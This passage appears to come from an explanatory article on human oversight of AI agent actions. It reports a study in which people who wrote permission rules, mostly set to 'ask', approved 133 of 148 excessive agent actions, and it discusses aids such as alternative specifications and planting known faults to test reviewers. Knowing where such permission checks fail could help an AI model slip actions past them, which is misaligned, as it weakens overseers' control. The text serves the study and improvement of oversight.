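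The people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their block rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. Yan compared the designs as wholes, so the experiment doesn't show why this group approved more. But it shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. This group also wrote its own rules, and people reviewing a model's rules might make different mistakes.

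Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. A reviewer can't accept every option when they conflict. A generator could easily supply the alternatives, for example one version of a rule that covers only deleting and another that also covers overwriting. This too is untested, and it fails if every version omits the same hazard.

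Before researchers settle which of these aids works, an organisation can test its own reviewers by planting known faults in the rules it sends them and counting how many they find. Anthropic's testers similarly received a dangerous command among ordinary ones. If reviewers find 6 of 20 planted omissions, they are probably missing most of the real ones too, provided the planted ones are about as hard to notice.
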